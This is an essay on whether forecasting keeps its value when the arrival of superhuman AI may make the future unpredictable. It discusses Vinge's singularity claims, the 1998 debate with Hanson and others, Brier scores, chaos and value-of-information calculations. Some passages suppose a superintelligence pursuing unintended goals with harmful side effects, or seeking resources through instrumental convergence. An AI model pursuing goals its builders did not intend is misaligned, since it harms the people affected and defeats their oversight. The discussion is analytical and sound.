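# Whether forecasting remains useful when a transition makes the future unpredictable

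## The claim that prediction stops at a transition

A forecast is a stated probability, or a range of values, for an event or quantity that someone can later check, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes by June. "Politics will get worse" is too vague to count. Every forecast relies on some regularity, such as a trend that has held for decades or the usual behaviour of voters. A transition is a change after which those regularities may no longer hold. The most discussed transition is the arrival of artificial intelligence more capable than humans, and some writers have claimed that nobody can predict anything that comes after it. If they are right and the transition is near, it is not obvious why anyone should keep making forecasts, at least for more than a few years ahead.

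Milder transitions have already happened. In one economic model of population growth, more people means more inventors, and better technology feeds more people. In the simplest version, population L grows at a rate proportional to its square, dL/dt = kL². The solution, L = 1/(k(T − t)), goes to infinity at a finite date T. Sandberg (2009) reviewed a number of these models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and noted that such a model can fit present and near-future growth well and still fail later, when some factor outside the model begins to matter. World population did leave the curve in the 1970s. A demographer who had extended the curve could have been right for years and then badly wrong, and she could not have foreseen the error from the equation alone.

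### A novelist's problem

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, first met the problem while writing fiction. For an early story he thought up an "IQ amplifier". In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that he meant to try the device on a chimpanzee and leave for later "the important story, the one with a human hero". The chimpanzee was easier to write because an author can work out what a less clever character will do. To write a hero far cleverer than any human, the author would have to supply thoughts he cannot have.

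In a magazine interview excerpted under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge dates his first use of the phrase "technological singularity" to a panel discussion in 1982. He reasoned that soon after a machine matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, writing as a novelist. The singularity made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, he wrote, and anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

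Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He forecast that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It could come from powerful computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that progress would then speed up sharply. Natural selection has to test its solutions in the world, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would outpace humans as humans outpaced other animals, and would build better minds on ever shorter time scales. Vinge called the result "a point where our models must be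 discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future.

Most of this argument is about speed, and speed by itself does not make a process unpredictable. The last step, from fast to unknowable, rests on the comparison with animals. Vinge acknowledged this, writing of what would happen a month or two after the event, "I have only analogies to point to". He also made several predictions in the same paper. As signs that the singularity was approaching, he listed the automation of higher and higher level jobs and the faster spread of ideas. If it was never going to come, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s.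 And although he thought nobody could prevent the event, he held that people were free to set the initial conditions so that things went less badly. That advice only makes sense if he thought he could tell, at least roughly, which conditions would lead to which outcomes after the singularity.

Vinge (2007) stated the practical conclusion most plainly in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk he gave that February in a seminar series on long-term thinking. He said that events beyond the singularity "are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that this, almost by definition, makes long-term thinking impractical in a future that contains a singularity. But if the singularity never comes, he said, planning beyond the next fifty years could have great practical importance, and he spent the rest of the talk on such futures. He still considered the singularity the most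 likely non-catastrophic outcome. At a 2010 conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) repeated that view and kept the window he had set in 1993, which now has about four years left.

The man who gave the claim its usual form thought planning was useless only after a certain event, if that event occurs. That view still allows planning for the years before the event and for futures in which it never occurs.

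### Strange is one thing, unpredictable another

Vinge is hard to assess partly because "singularity" now covers incompatible ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The accelerating-change school holds that technology speeds up its own progress. Its strong claim is that this progress follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise forecasts of when a given technology will arrive. The intelligence-explosion school holds that smarter minds can make still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average, until the process reaches physical limits. The third school, the event horizon, is Vinge's.

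Its core claim is that humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that a future in which this is no longer true will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He argues that you have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move, so you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it will do.

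The core claims of all three schools support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, but the strong claims conflict. Extending the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can predict what such a mind will do and the strong explosion claim that progress would by then be far faster than the old trend. Enthusiasts may therefore disagree about whether the singularity makes the future calculable or unpredictable.

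Whether forecasting remains useful depends on whether the core claim, that the future will be very strange, leads to the strong claim, that every question about it becomes hopeless. The core claim does not imply the strong one, and it is itself a useful prediction because it gives forecasters a reason to distrust trend lines and spread their probabilities widely. The chess example does not establish the strong claim either. It shows that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger player's next move, but Vinge's critics have replied that other kinds of question remain open to prediction.

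In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them before a two-week open debate on an email list (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In his replies, Vinge quotes Hanson's own complaint that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept a great many smart people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. Hanson borrowed a comparison from Anders Sandberg, another commentator, who had said that the claim ends all further inquiry, as "It is the Will of God" does for believers. Some of Vinge's admirers were scolding people who tried to analyse the period, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them.

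The objection that the claim discourages inquiry does not show that the claim is false, but it did lead Vinge to state a weaker version. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that a human-level mind can understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said a more level-headed picture had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He liked speculating about superhuman minds, and thought it "a matter of life and death" that people do so if the change came slowly.

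At first this contented his critic. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", and that the new wording was hard to object to. Nine days later, in the email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he threw up his hands: Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. Both reactions are fair. "Less understandable" is hard to object to precisely because it commits its author to so little. Nor did Vinge settle on it afterwards. To a conference of computing professionals Vinge (2005) described what comes after the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances, which is the mild form, and two years later he was back to the flatworm at the opera. (The most extreme wording is older than either. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps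 in a collection of predictions, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point".)

### How to tell where a horizon lies

To say that the future is "less predictable", we need a way to measure predictability. One measure forecasters use is calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

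Another measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If a forecaster gives three events 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens, her squared errors are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which average 0.18. Despite one bad miss, she did better than someone who answered 50% to everything, who would have scored 0.25.

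Calibration alone does not show that a forecaster knows anything about individual events. If three in ten events on a long list will happen, a forecaster who knows only that proportion can give each event a 30% chance and be perfectly calibrated, without knowing which events are more likely than others. His Brier score would be 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, a reasonable stand-in for the score of an uninformed guess.

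We can use that benchmark to define a prediction horizon exactly, as the point in time beyond which a forecaster does no better than an uninformed guess on a given question. If our forecaster predicts events on the list one, five and twenty years ahead, her horizon is the point where her score rises to 0.21 and stays there.

Defined this way, a horizon depends on both the question and the forecaster. An astronomer can say when the Moon will cover the Sun in 2100, but nobody can say today whether clouds will hide the eclipse, beyond quoting how often that place is cloudy in that month. A meteorologist with satellite data can forecast the weather further ahead than a farmer looking at the sky. Better tools do not always help, though. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence, who observes that anyone who tests the sensitivity of time-series predictions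 learns how quickly uncertainty accumulates, until things become "too misty to compute" and more computing power makes no difference.

The phrase "prediction horizon" has also been used to mean the singularity. Sandberg lists it among nine meanings of the term, credits it to Vinge, and defines it as change that makes the future impossible to predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience". Vinge had agreed in 1998 that he meant to convey a horizon, but also a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. Even Sandberg's definition refers to what people know now, and they may know more later. The strong claim goes much further than a horizon in the measured sense, since it requires every human forecaster's horizon, on every question worth asking, to fall at or before the same event.

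People sometimes talk as if they had already reached such a point. In 2000, a contributor to a mailing list on the subject reported that most of his friends had given up predicting their own lives even one or two years ahead, and wondered whether the singularity had begun. Sandberg (2000) replied that they were really giving up their own rationality, though he granted that the future is highly unpredictable. The anecdote is evidence of how the friends felt about forecasting, but nobody had checked whether their predictions would have been more accurate than guesses.

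### Past the event horizon, with dates

The same tension appears in current statements about AI. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in which he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon. A few lines later he forecast that systems that produce novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. Forecasters disagree widely about when the transition will come. As of July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median year of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Those later dates assume that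 general AI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition of it, which is performing better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Someone who fully accepted the strong claim in 2026 would expect the future to stay predictable for roughly two more years on the earliest of these dates, and about twenty-four on the latest.

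Three questions need answers before anyone gives up on forecasting. What does a transition make unpredictable, and what does it leave predictable? What is a forecast for, and can it do that job if it reaches only as far as the transition? Which planning methods still work when the probabilities are unreliable?

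## Kinds of unpredictability and what each leaves predictable

People call the future unpredictable for several largely unrelated reasons. A small error in today's measurements can ruin next month's weather forecast. An economist in 1800 could not account for machines nobody had invented yet. A chess player cannot foresee the next move of someone who plays better than she does. A forecaster may also have no similar past cases to learn from, or may never have thought of the outcome that actually occurs. AI more capable than humans could cause all five problems at once. Each problem makes some forecasts unreliable but not others. The claim that nobody can predict anything after the transition is true only if the five problems together make every forecast unreliable.

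### Small errors that grow

Some systems follow exact rules but still can't be forecast far ahead. Every measurement has some error, and the error grows over time until it is as wide as the range of possible outcomes and the forecast contains no information. In *The Open Universe*, the philosopher Karl Popper used this point against Laplace's idea that a mind with enough knowledge of the present could calculate the entire future. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, thought Popper was right. He noted that Popper relied on a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, and that Popper would now probably cite chaos theory, which uses deterministic models to explain behaviour that looks random, such as turbulence.

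Better data can help very little, as a short calculation shows. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. If we write x as sin²(πθ), then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), so each step doubles θ and any error in it. A forecaster who knows θ to one part in a billion loses track of it after 30 steps, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. Measuring θ a thousand times more precisely gives her only ten more steps, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

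Yet the same system is very predictable in other respects. From almost any starting point, x averages 0.5 in the long run and is below 0.25 a third of the time. A forecaster can give only these long-run proportions for where x will be at step 1,000, but she can forecast the average of the next 10,000 values to within about 0.01. Weather and climate differ in much the same way.

These averages hold only for this rule, however. If someone changes the 4 to 3.2, x soon alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80, and its average rises to 0.66. No amount of data from the old rule would have revealed that. A transition may well change the rules in this way, and the old averages would then be misleading because the rule had changed, not because of sensitivity to small errors. Anyone who knew the new rule could work out the new averages.

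Some systems seem to allow no shortcut, so the only way to learn their state at step 1,000 is to run all 1,000 steps. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld showing that some of these systems are still predictable at a coarse scale. They studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple local rules, and built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals while ignoring the small-scale detail. A given society or economy may not have a coarse description that works, but the unpredictability of its details does not show that its large-scale behaviour is unpredictable too.

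### Knowledge nobody has yet

Popper's better-known argument appears in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, by which he meant the view that history follows laws or patterns from which we can predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
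2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course that history will take.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicists aim at such a theory, so historicism fails.

Popper considered step 2 decisive, and he defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Someone who predicted the full contents of the theory of relativity in 1900 would have discovered the theory then. He also claimed to have a formal proof, based on the idea that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results. McDonough's main illustration is Malthus, who predicted that population growth and limited resources would lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not allow for what people would later learn about food production, land management and population control.

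McDonough gives another example, in which the forecast itself is the new knowledge. Marx published a theory of how capitalism would collapse. Capitalists could learn of the dangers from it and change their practices to prevent the revolution. Forecasts of AI face the same problem because the governments and companies they describe also read them.

Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries but much less so about when they will arrive. For decades, engineers and investors have forecast the density of transistors on a chip without knowing how anyone would build the later chips. Sandberg used this case in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas that Hanson organised. He noted that the trend pointed to nanoscale components by around 2020, but warned that it depended on industry expectations and demand for computing power. If the components came ten years late, those expectations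 and that demand might weaken or push development in another direction. Such a forecast can therefore fail, but making it does not require knowing what engineers have yet to discover. People can also predict some limits of future knowledge. If mathematicians have proved that no method exists for solving a problem, nobody will discover one later.

Step 3 is also stronger than steps 1 and 2 justify. If new knowledge strongly influences history, then history is unpredictable where it depends on that knowledge, but some of history may not depend on it. Popper quickly conceded something similar, writing that his argument leaves room for some social predictions, such as predictions from economic theories that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. McDonough adds that such predictions lose their reliability within years and are worth little 50 or 100 years out.

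The argument is hard to use in support of the strong claim, because it also applies to forecasts of the transition itself. Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, used it against futurists who forecast a singularity, objecting that they treat exponential trends as laws of history and claim scientific status for their forecasts. A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive between 2005 and 2030 is a forecast about the growth of knowledge, so anyone who accepts step 2 at full strength has to give it up, along with all forecasts about what follows. Accepting only the weaker version, about content, allows that forecast, but it also allows some forecasts about what comes later.

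### An opponent who plays better

Yudkowsky pointed out that a weaker player cannot predict all of Deep Blue's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play those moves and would be at least as good as Deep Blue. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference work Arbital, limits this conclusion to domains too complicated for perfect play. That excludes noughts and crosses, where even a perfect machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, according to another entry, *Cognitive uncontainability*.

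Yampolskiy turns the argument into a general proof. Superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition. But he claims to prove only that nobody can predict its specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he says outright that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible. One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. The entry does say "without machine aid", and the paper calculation would take far too long to be useful. Still, the reader has a point, because the person lacks time and computing power, not the ability to follow the program's reasoning.

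Someone who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still easily predict that it will beat an ordinary player. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes its title from this combination of less confidence about actions and more confidence about their outcomes. It explains the combination with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. You can always make these probabilities calibrated, for example by giving 5% to each move when there are 20 legal moves. RandomBlue chooses each of its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. In any position, you therefore have the same expectations about where either machine will move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

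For example, suppose that in each position you assign a total probability of 10% to moves that are losing blunders, because you don't recognize them as blunders. Deep Blue's search rules those moves out. RandomBlue plays one of them every ten moves on average, so its chance of getting through a 40-move game without a blunder is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

You should also react to surprising moves from the two programs in opposite ways. Deep Blue plays the legal move that it estimates has the highest chance of winning. If it plays a move you didn't expect, that move is probably better than you had realised, and you should expect to do worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays a move you considered unlikely, the randomly chosen move is probably bad, and you should expect to win sooner.

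The same beliefs about every move can go with different beliefs about who will win, which seems odd. This couldn't happen to a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who would follow each move to its consequences and know which ones were blunders. Everyone else has to rely on knowing that Deep Blue chooses each move because it leads towards a win, a fact that the probabilities for single moves leave out.

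Predicting an outcome from a system's goal requires knowing the goal, and outside chess the goal may be unclear. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had built it to. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", or may not know it precisely at all. He adds that there are many ways to reach any goal and that most have harmful side effects. So even when we know the goal, we may learn little from it about the effects a bystander cares about. If a machine's goal is to maximise a factory's output, we can predict high output, but not whether the factory will pollute the river next to it.

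An observer may be surer of an agent's means than of its ends, because agents with very different goals need many of the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Arbital illustrates this with explorers who find an enormous alien machine. Without any idea what the whole machine was for, they could guess from its metal pipes that something needed a rigid, lasting shape, and from its superconducting cables that something needed electricity moved efficiently. This kind of inference works best when there is already something to inspect. A forecaster who writes before the transition has no such machine to inspect, and has to rely on the general expectation that capable agents will want things like energy.

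The chess example also depends on one player being much stronger than the other. If Deep Blue plays a copy of itself, we know both sides' goals but still cannot predict the winner. A world with one dominant AI system would be easier to predict by this method than a world with several well-matched ones.

### No similar past cases

Many ordinary forecasts start from a count of similar past cases. To estimate how likely a new restaurant is to survive three years, you look up what fraction of restaurants do. The worry about a transition is that it either has no similar past cases or makes the old ones dissimilar, so a count can't give a probability for what comes next.

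Popper illustrated this with a caterpillar, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making. Watching one caterpillar develop, however carefully, doesn't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Naturalists can predict it because other caterpillars have done so before. Human history is a single process, so on this view we have no earlier cases to predict from.

The usual remedy is to accept looser comparisons, but a handful of them still leaves a forecast very uncertain. If something happened in s of n similar cases, Laplace's rule estimates the probability that it will happen in the next one as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a forecaster finds three past transitions that she considers similar, and growth sped up after all three. The rule gives 4/5. But if she began with no opinion about the true frequency, she should now be 95% confident only that it lies between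 about 40% and 99%. With thirty cases out of thirty, the range would start at about 89%. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2, which is just a guess.

She also has to choose which cases count as similar, and the 1998 discussion shows how much this choice affects the forecast. Vinge expected very rapid progress after superhuman intelligence, mostly by analogy with the rise of humans among animals. Hanson looked at cases where people had become more capable. IQ scores had risen steadily for a century. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up progress in chips. These cases suggest that the gains from better minds level off. They are more numerous and easier to check than Vinge's, but they all involve tools or schooling that helped human workers, not a machine that does the whole job, so neither choice of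 cases is obviously right.

Another commentator, the software researcher Alexander Chislenko, used a different set, the trends that earlier futurists had extended. When population growth slowed, people began plotting energy consumption. When that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, and then, before that had slowed, to computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally watch whatever is about to peak. Vinge agreed, but replied that computing deserves special attention regardless of fashion, because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence.

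A shortage of past cases matters less when a forecast relies on a mechanism. No spacecraft had visited Neptune before Voyager 2 arrived in 1989, but engineers could predict when it would get there from the laws of motion, which they had tested on other objects. A transition doesn't affect these forecasts as long as the mechanism still operates, so they are most reliable in physics and least reliable where the mechanism is human custom.

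### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can calculate or measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A bet on a fair die involves risk. Suppose instead that a jar holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You face Knightian uncertainty about drawing a black ball, because its probability could be anything from 0 to 2/3. But you still know that the chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, and of drawing either black or yellow, 2/3.

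Unawareness is a different problem. A person is unaware of an outcome if she has not thought of it, and so gives it no probability. She reaches into the jar and pulls out a key. Someone facing Knightian uncertainty can at least list what might happen, and can often learn more by drawing a few balls. Someone who is unaware has an incomplete list and may not know it. (Planners often meet both problems inside what they call deep uncertainty, where experts do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.)

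The argument from unawareness begins with the fact that a forecaster can only give a probability to an outcome she has described. If her probabilities for the outcomes on her list add up to 100%, but something outside the list could happen, their total is too high, and she can't tell from the list by how much.

Arbital illustrates what it calls strong cognitive uncontainability with someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He might understand the idea of running river water over nearby surfaces. But if you showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining it, he would not recognise it as a solution, because he would not know the facts that make it work. A more capable agent may likewise win by means that humans did not imagine and would not understand if they saw them. The man could still have predicted that people with much better tools would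 have cooler houses, because he understands the goal even though he does not know the means.

Unawareness is less of a problem when a question's possible answers cover every outcome. "Will more people be alive in 2100 than today?" can only be answered yes or no, so causes the forecaster never imagined can make her probability wrong but cannot add a third answer. For an open-ended question, she can list the outcomes she thinks of and reserve some probability for "something else". If her past lists missed the actual outcome 15 times in 100, she might reserve 15% and scale four outcomes from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% down to 34%, 25.5%, 17% and 8.5%. She cannot use the reserved 15% to work out what to prepare for. After a transition, her lists would probably miss the outcome more often, and with no similar cases she cannot estimate how much more often.

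Imagination helps to some extent. In the 1998 discussion, Mitchell Porter suggested that people list the questions on which their pictures of the singularity differ and treat each question as one axis of a grid. Each empty cell is then a combination of answers that nobody has explored, though the grid still leaves out any question that nobody has thought of.

### What Vinge's critics thought they could see

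One good prediction about the period after the transition would refute the strong claim, and several people in the 1998 discussion proposed possible ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began by separating claims that Vinge had combined. He doubted that unpredictability would follow even if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast. He considered unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that nobody can know anything about the later world, and he noted that this would leave no reason to try to steer towards a good one.

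In predictions that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

Bostrom then proposed the track hypothesis, which compares possible courses of development to tracks, each ending in a state fixed by the values in control. He argued that people will build the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence their values. Advanced technology will give these beings great power to make the world fit their values, and they will have no reason to change the most fundamental ones. Once a set of values is in control, the world will therefore move towards the state those values rank highest and stay there. On this view, we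 would predict the long-run future by listing the values that many influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is created, and that list might be fairly short.

The hypothesis predicts the outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, much as one can predict a checkmate without predicting the moves. It also answers the objection about unknown goals, provided the superintelligence has the goals its builders intended. Bostrom admitted that it might not. A superintelligence could in principle exist only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one, and he treated unintended values as the product of a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, the list of possible values has to include ones that nobody holds, and it is no longer short. The hypothesis also works less well if power stays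 divided among agents with different values, since the outcome then depends on how they bargain or fight. Bostrom conceded that even someone who knew the right track might be unable to work out what physical arrangement would maximise the chosen value, or what it would be like to live in it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that we can predict something if we have reason not to give every possible future the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, people could give a Clinton victory a very high probability, though not certainty. By that standard, ruling out even a few possibilities counts as progress, and physics rules out some. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody ever will. In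 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So present knowledge may imply limits on future technology that nobody has yet worked out.

Nielsen's example from computer science is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of its wiring. Mathematicians have proved that ordinary deterministic computers cannot solve it efficiently. Nielsen overstated this result by saying that it covers quantum computers as well. Most specialists would expect that to be true, but nobody has proved it. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that humans can state and whose success they can measure would be attainable. In his reply, he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not attainable.

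Nielsen also questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over everything humans care about. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines dominance, and they mostly do not compete for the same things. If machines came to dominate a niche that humans do not occupy, parts of human life would continue unchanged and remain just as predictable. Vinge liked the comparison and thought coexistence plausible.

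Hanson disputed the comparison that the strong claim depends on, that superhuman minds are to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that minds do not fall into a single ranking in which each is incomprehensible to those below it. Goldfish can't understand humans because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can use general language, abstract reasoning and a growing science of minds to think about minds more capable than their own. He saw no sharp horizon, and wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

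Damien Sullivan made a bolder version of this argument. He wrote that many people can act as universal computers, in that they can follow any procedure step by step. A superior mind might then differ from ours as a computer with more memory differs from one with less, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He did not deny that beings who thought a thousand times faster might overwhelm us. Vinge described a superhuman that fits the milder view, a creature whose conscious part is no deeper than a human's but draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

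Hanson is persuasive about understanding superhuman minds, but as Nielsen remarked, understanding something does not necessarily mean being able to predict it. For example, you can completely understand the rule by which θ generates a number and still be unable to predict the number after 30 steps. Similarly, someone who can understand superhuman minds in principle may be far too slow to anticipate them.

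Forecasters could measure the difference between a wall and a fog. With a wall, Brier scores should jump to the level of an uninformed guess on every question at the same date, whereas with fog they should worsen gradually, and much sooner on some questions than on others. The five sources of unpredictability suggest fog, because they affect different questions and none affects them all.

### Predictions too general to use

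A defender of Vinge can accept all of this and still doubt that it is useful. The speed of light will limit an AI system whichever law a government passes, so knowing about the limit does not help the government choose a law. Nielsen himself called his constraints "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is what most people want to know. Bostrom's tracks are more useful for making decisions, because the track depends on whose values end up in control, and people can try to influence that. But he gave no probability for any track, so nobody can yet score his tracks as a forecast.

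This objection is right about many of the predictions that survive, but it assumes that only detailed predictions can guide action. Hal Finney gave a counterexample in the email debate that followed the symposium. Butterflies don't understand why people act as they do, but they avoid large animals, which saves some of them from collectors. Ants and cockroaches do very well around humans with equally crude models of us. Finney said we should ask whether the insects' model predicts us at the level of detail the insects use, and it often does. Humans might likewise draw simple, useful conclusions about minds they could never follow in detail.

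A crude rule can protect whoever follows it as long as the threat is of a familiar kind. For example, running from footsteps doesn't protect a cockroach from poisoned bait.

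## Why a forecast made before the transition can be worth having

Finney's insects do well with a model that contains almost no information about people, because they only have to decide whether to run. Decision analysts also judge information by its use in a decision. They define its value as how much better a person can expect her decision to turn out if she makes it after receiving the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual measures. If she is indifferent to risk, the value is her expected gain in money. Otherwise, analysts use either her expected gain in utility or the highest price she should pay for the information.

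Suppose she must choose an act a, and her payoff u(a, s) also depends on some unknown fact s. A forecaster offers to tell her f. The value of the forecast is

V = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | f) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, s))

To calculate the first term, she finds the best act given each forecast she might receive, then averages what she expects from those acts. The second term is what she expects from the act that looks best now. V can't be negative, because she can always ignore the forecast. It is zero if no forecast she might receive would change what she does.

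The case for forecasting in the shadow of a transition follows from this definition:

1. A forecast is worth what it adds to people's decisions.
2. Some decisions pay off before the transition, and others depend on when it comes.
3. The facts that settle those decisions lie inside the forecaster's prediction horizon.
4. So a forecaster who knows nothing about the aftermath can still make valuable forecasts.

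Premise 2 is easy to accept. A hospital that forecasts next winter's flu admissions can hire the right number of nurses and get the full benefit by spring, whatever happens in 2040. Premise 3 is a claim about evidence, so it has to be checked case by case. It is safe to assume for flu admissions but much less certain for the date of the transition itself, since forecasters' dates for general AI range from 2028 to 2050.

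### Two projects

A research group can take on one of two projects. The quick one is worth 60 regardless of when the transition comes. The slow one is worth 100 if the transition comes late, but 0 if it comes early, because machines will then do the work before the group finishes. The group thinks an early transition and a late one are equally likely.

Without a forecast, the slow project is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the group should choose the quick one, which is worth 60. Now suppose a forecaster always knows whether the transition will come early or late. Half the time she will answer "late", and the group will do the slow project and earn 100. The other half she will answer "early", and the group will do the quick one and earn 60. The average is 80, compared with 60 without her, so her forecast is worth 20.

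If she is right only 80% of the time, the slow project is worth 80 after she answers "late" and 20 after she answers "early". The group still follows her advice, earns 70 on average, and gains 10 from the forecast. In general, if she is right with probability q, the forecast adds 50q − 30, which falls to zero at q = 0.6. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time or less adds nothing, because even when she answers "late" the slow project looks no better than the quick one. (If she were wrong more than 60% of the time, and the group knew it, she would be useful again, since it could do the opposite.)

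She only has to forecast whether the transition will come before the slow project is finished. She doesn't have to name a year or describe the world after the transition.

The forecaster who is right 60% of the time knows something. If she honestly states probabilities of 60% and 40%, her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%. The question is therefore inside her prediction horizon, but her forecast is still worthless to this group. It would be worth 4.5 to a group whose quick project paid 51. Information tends to be worth most when the options are nearly tied. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites proofs of this for a choice between accepting and rejecting a gamble, provided that only the average payoffs change and the spread of outcomes stays the same. In the example, a perfect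 forecast is worth 25 if the quick project pays 50, but only 5 if it pays 90.

Both projects may also have effects after the transition that nobody can estimate. If the expected value of those effects is the same for both, say U, the group is comparing 60 + U with 50 + U, and U cancels however large or uncertain it is. It cancels only on that condition. (The group might also have a third option, such as starting the slow project and reviewing it halfway, which would change the sums.)

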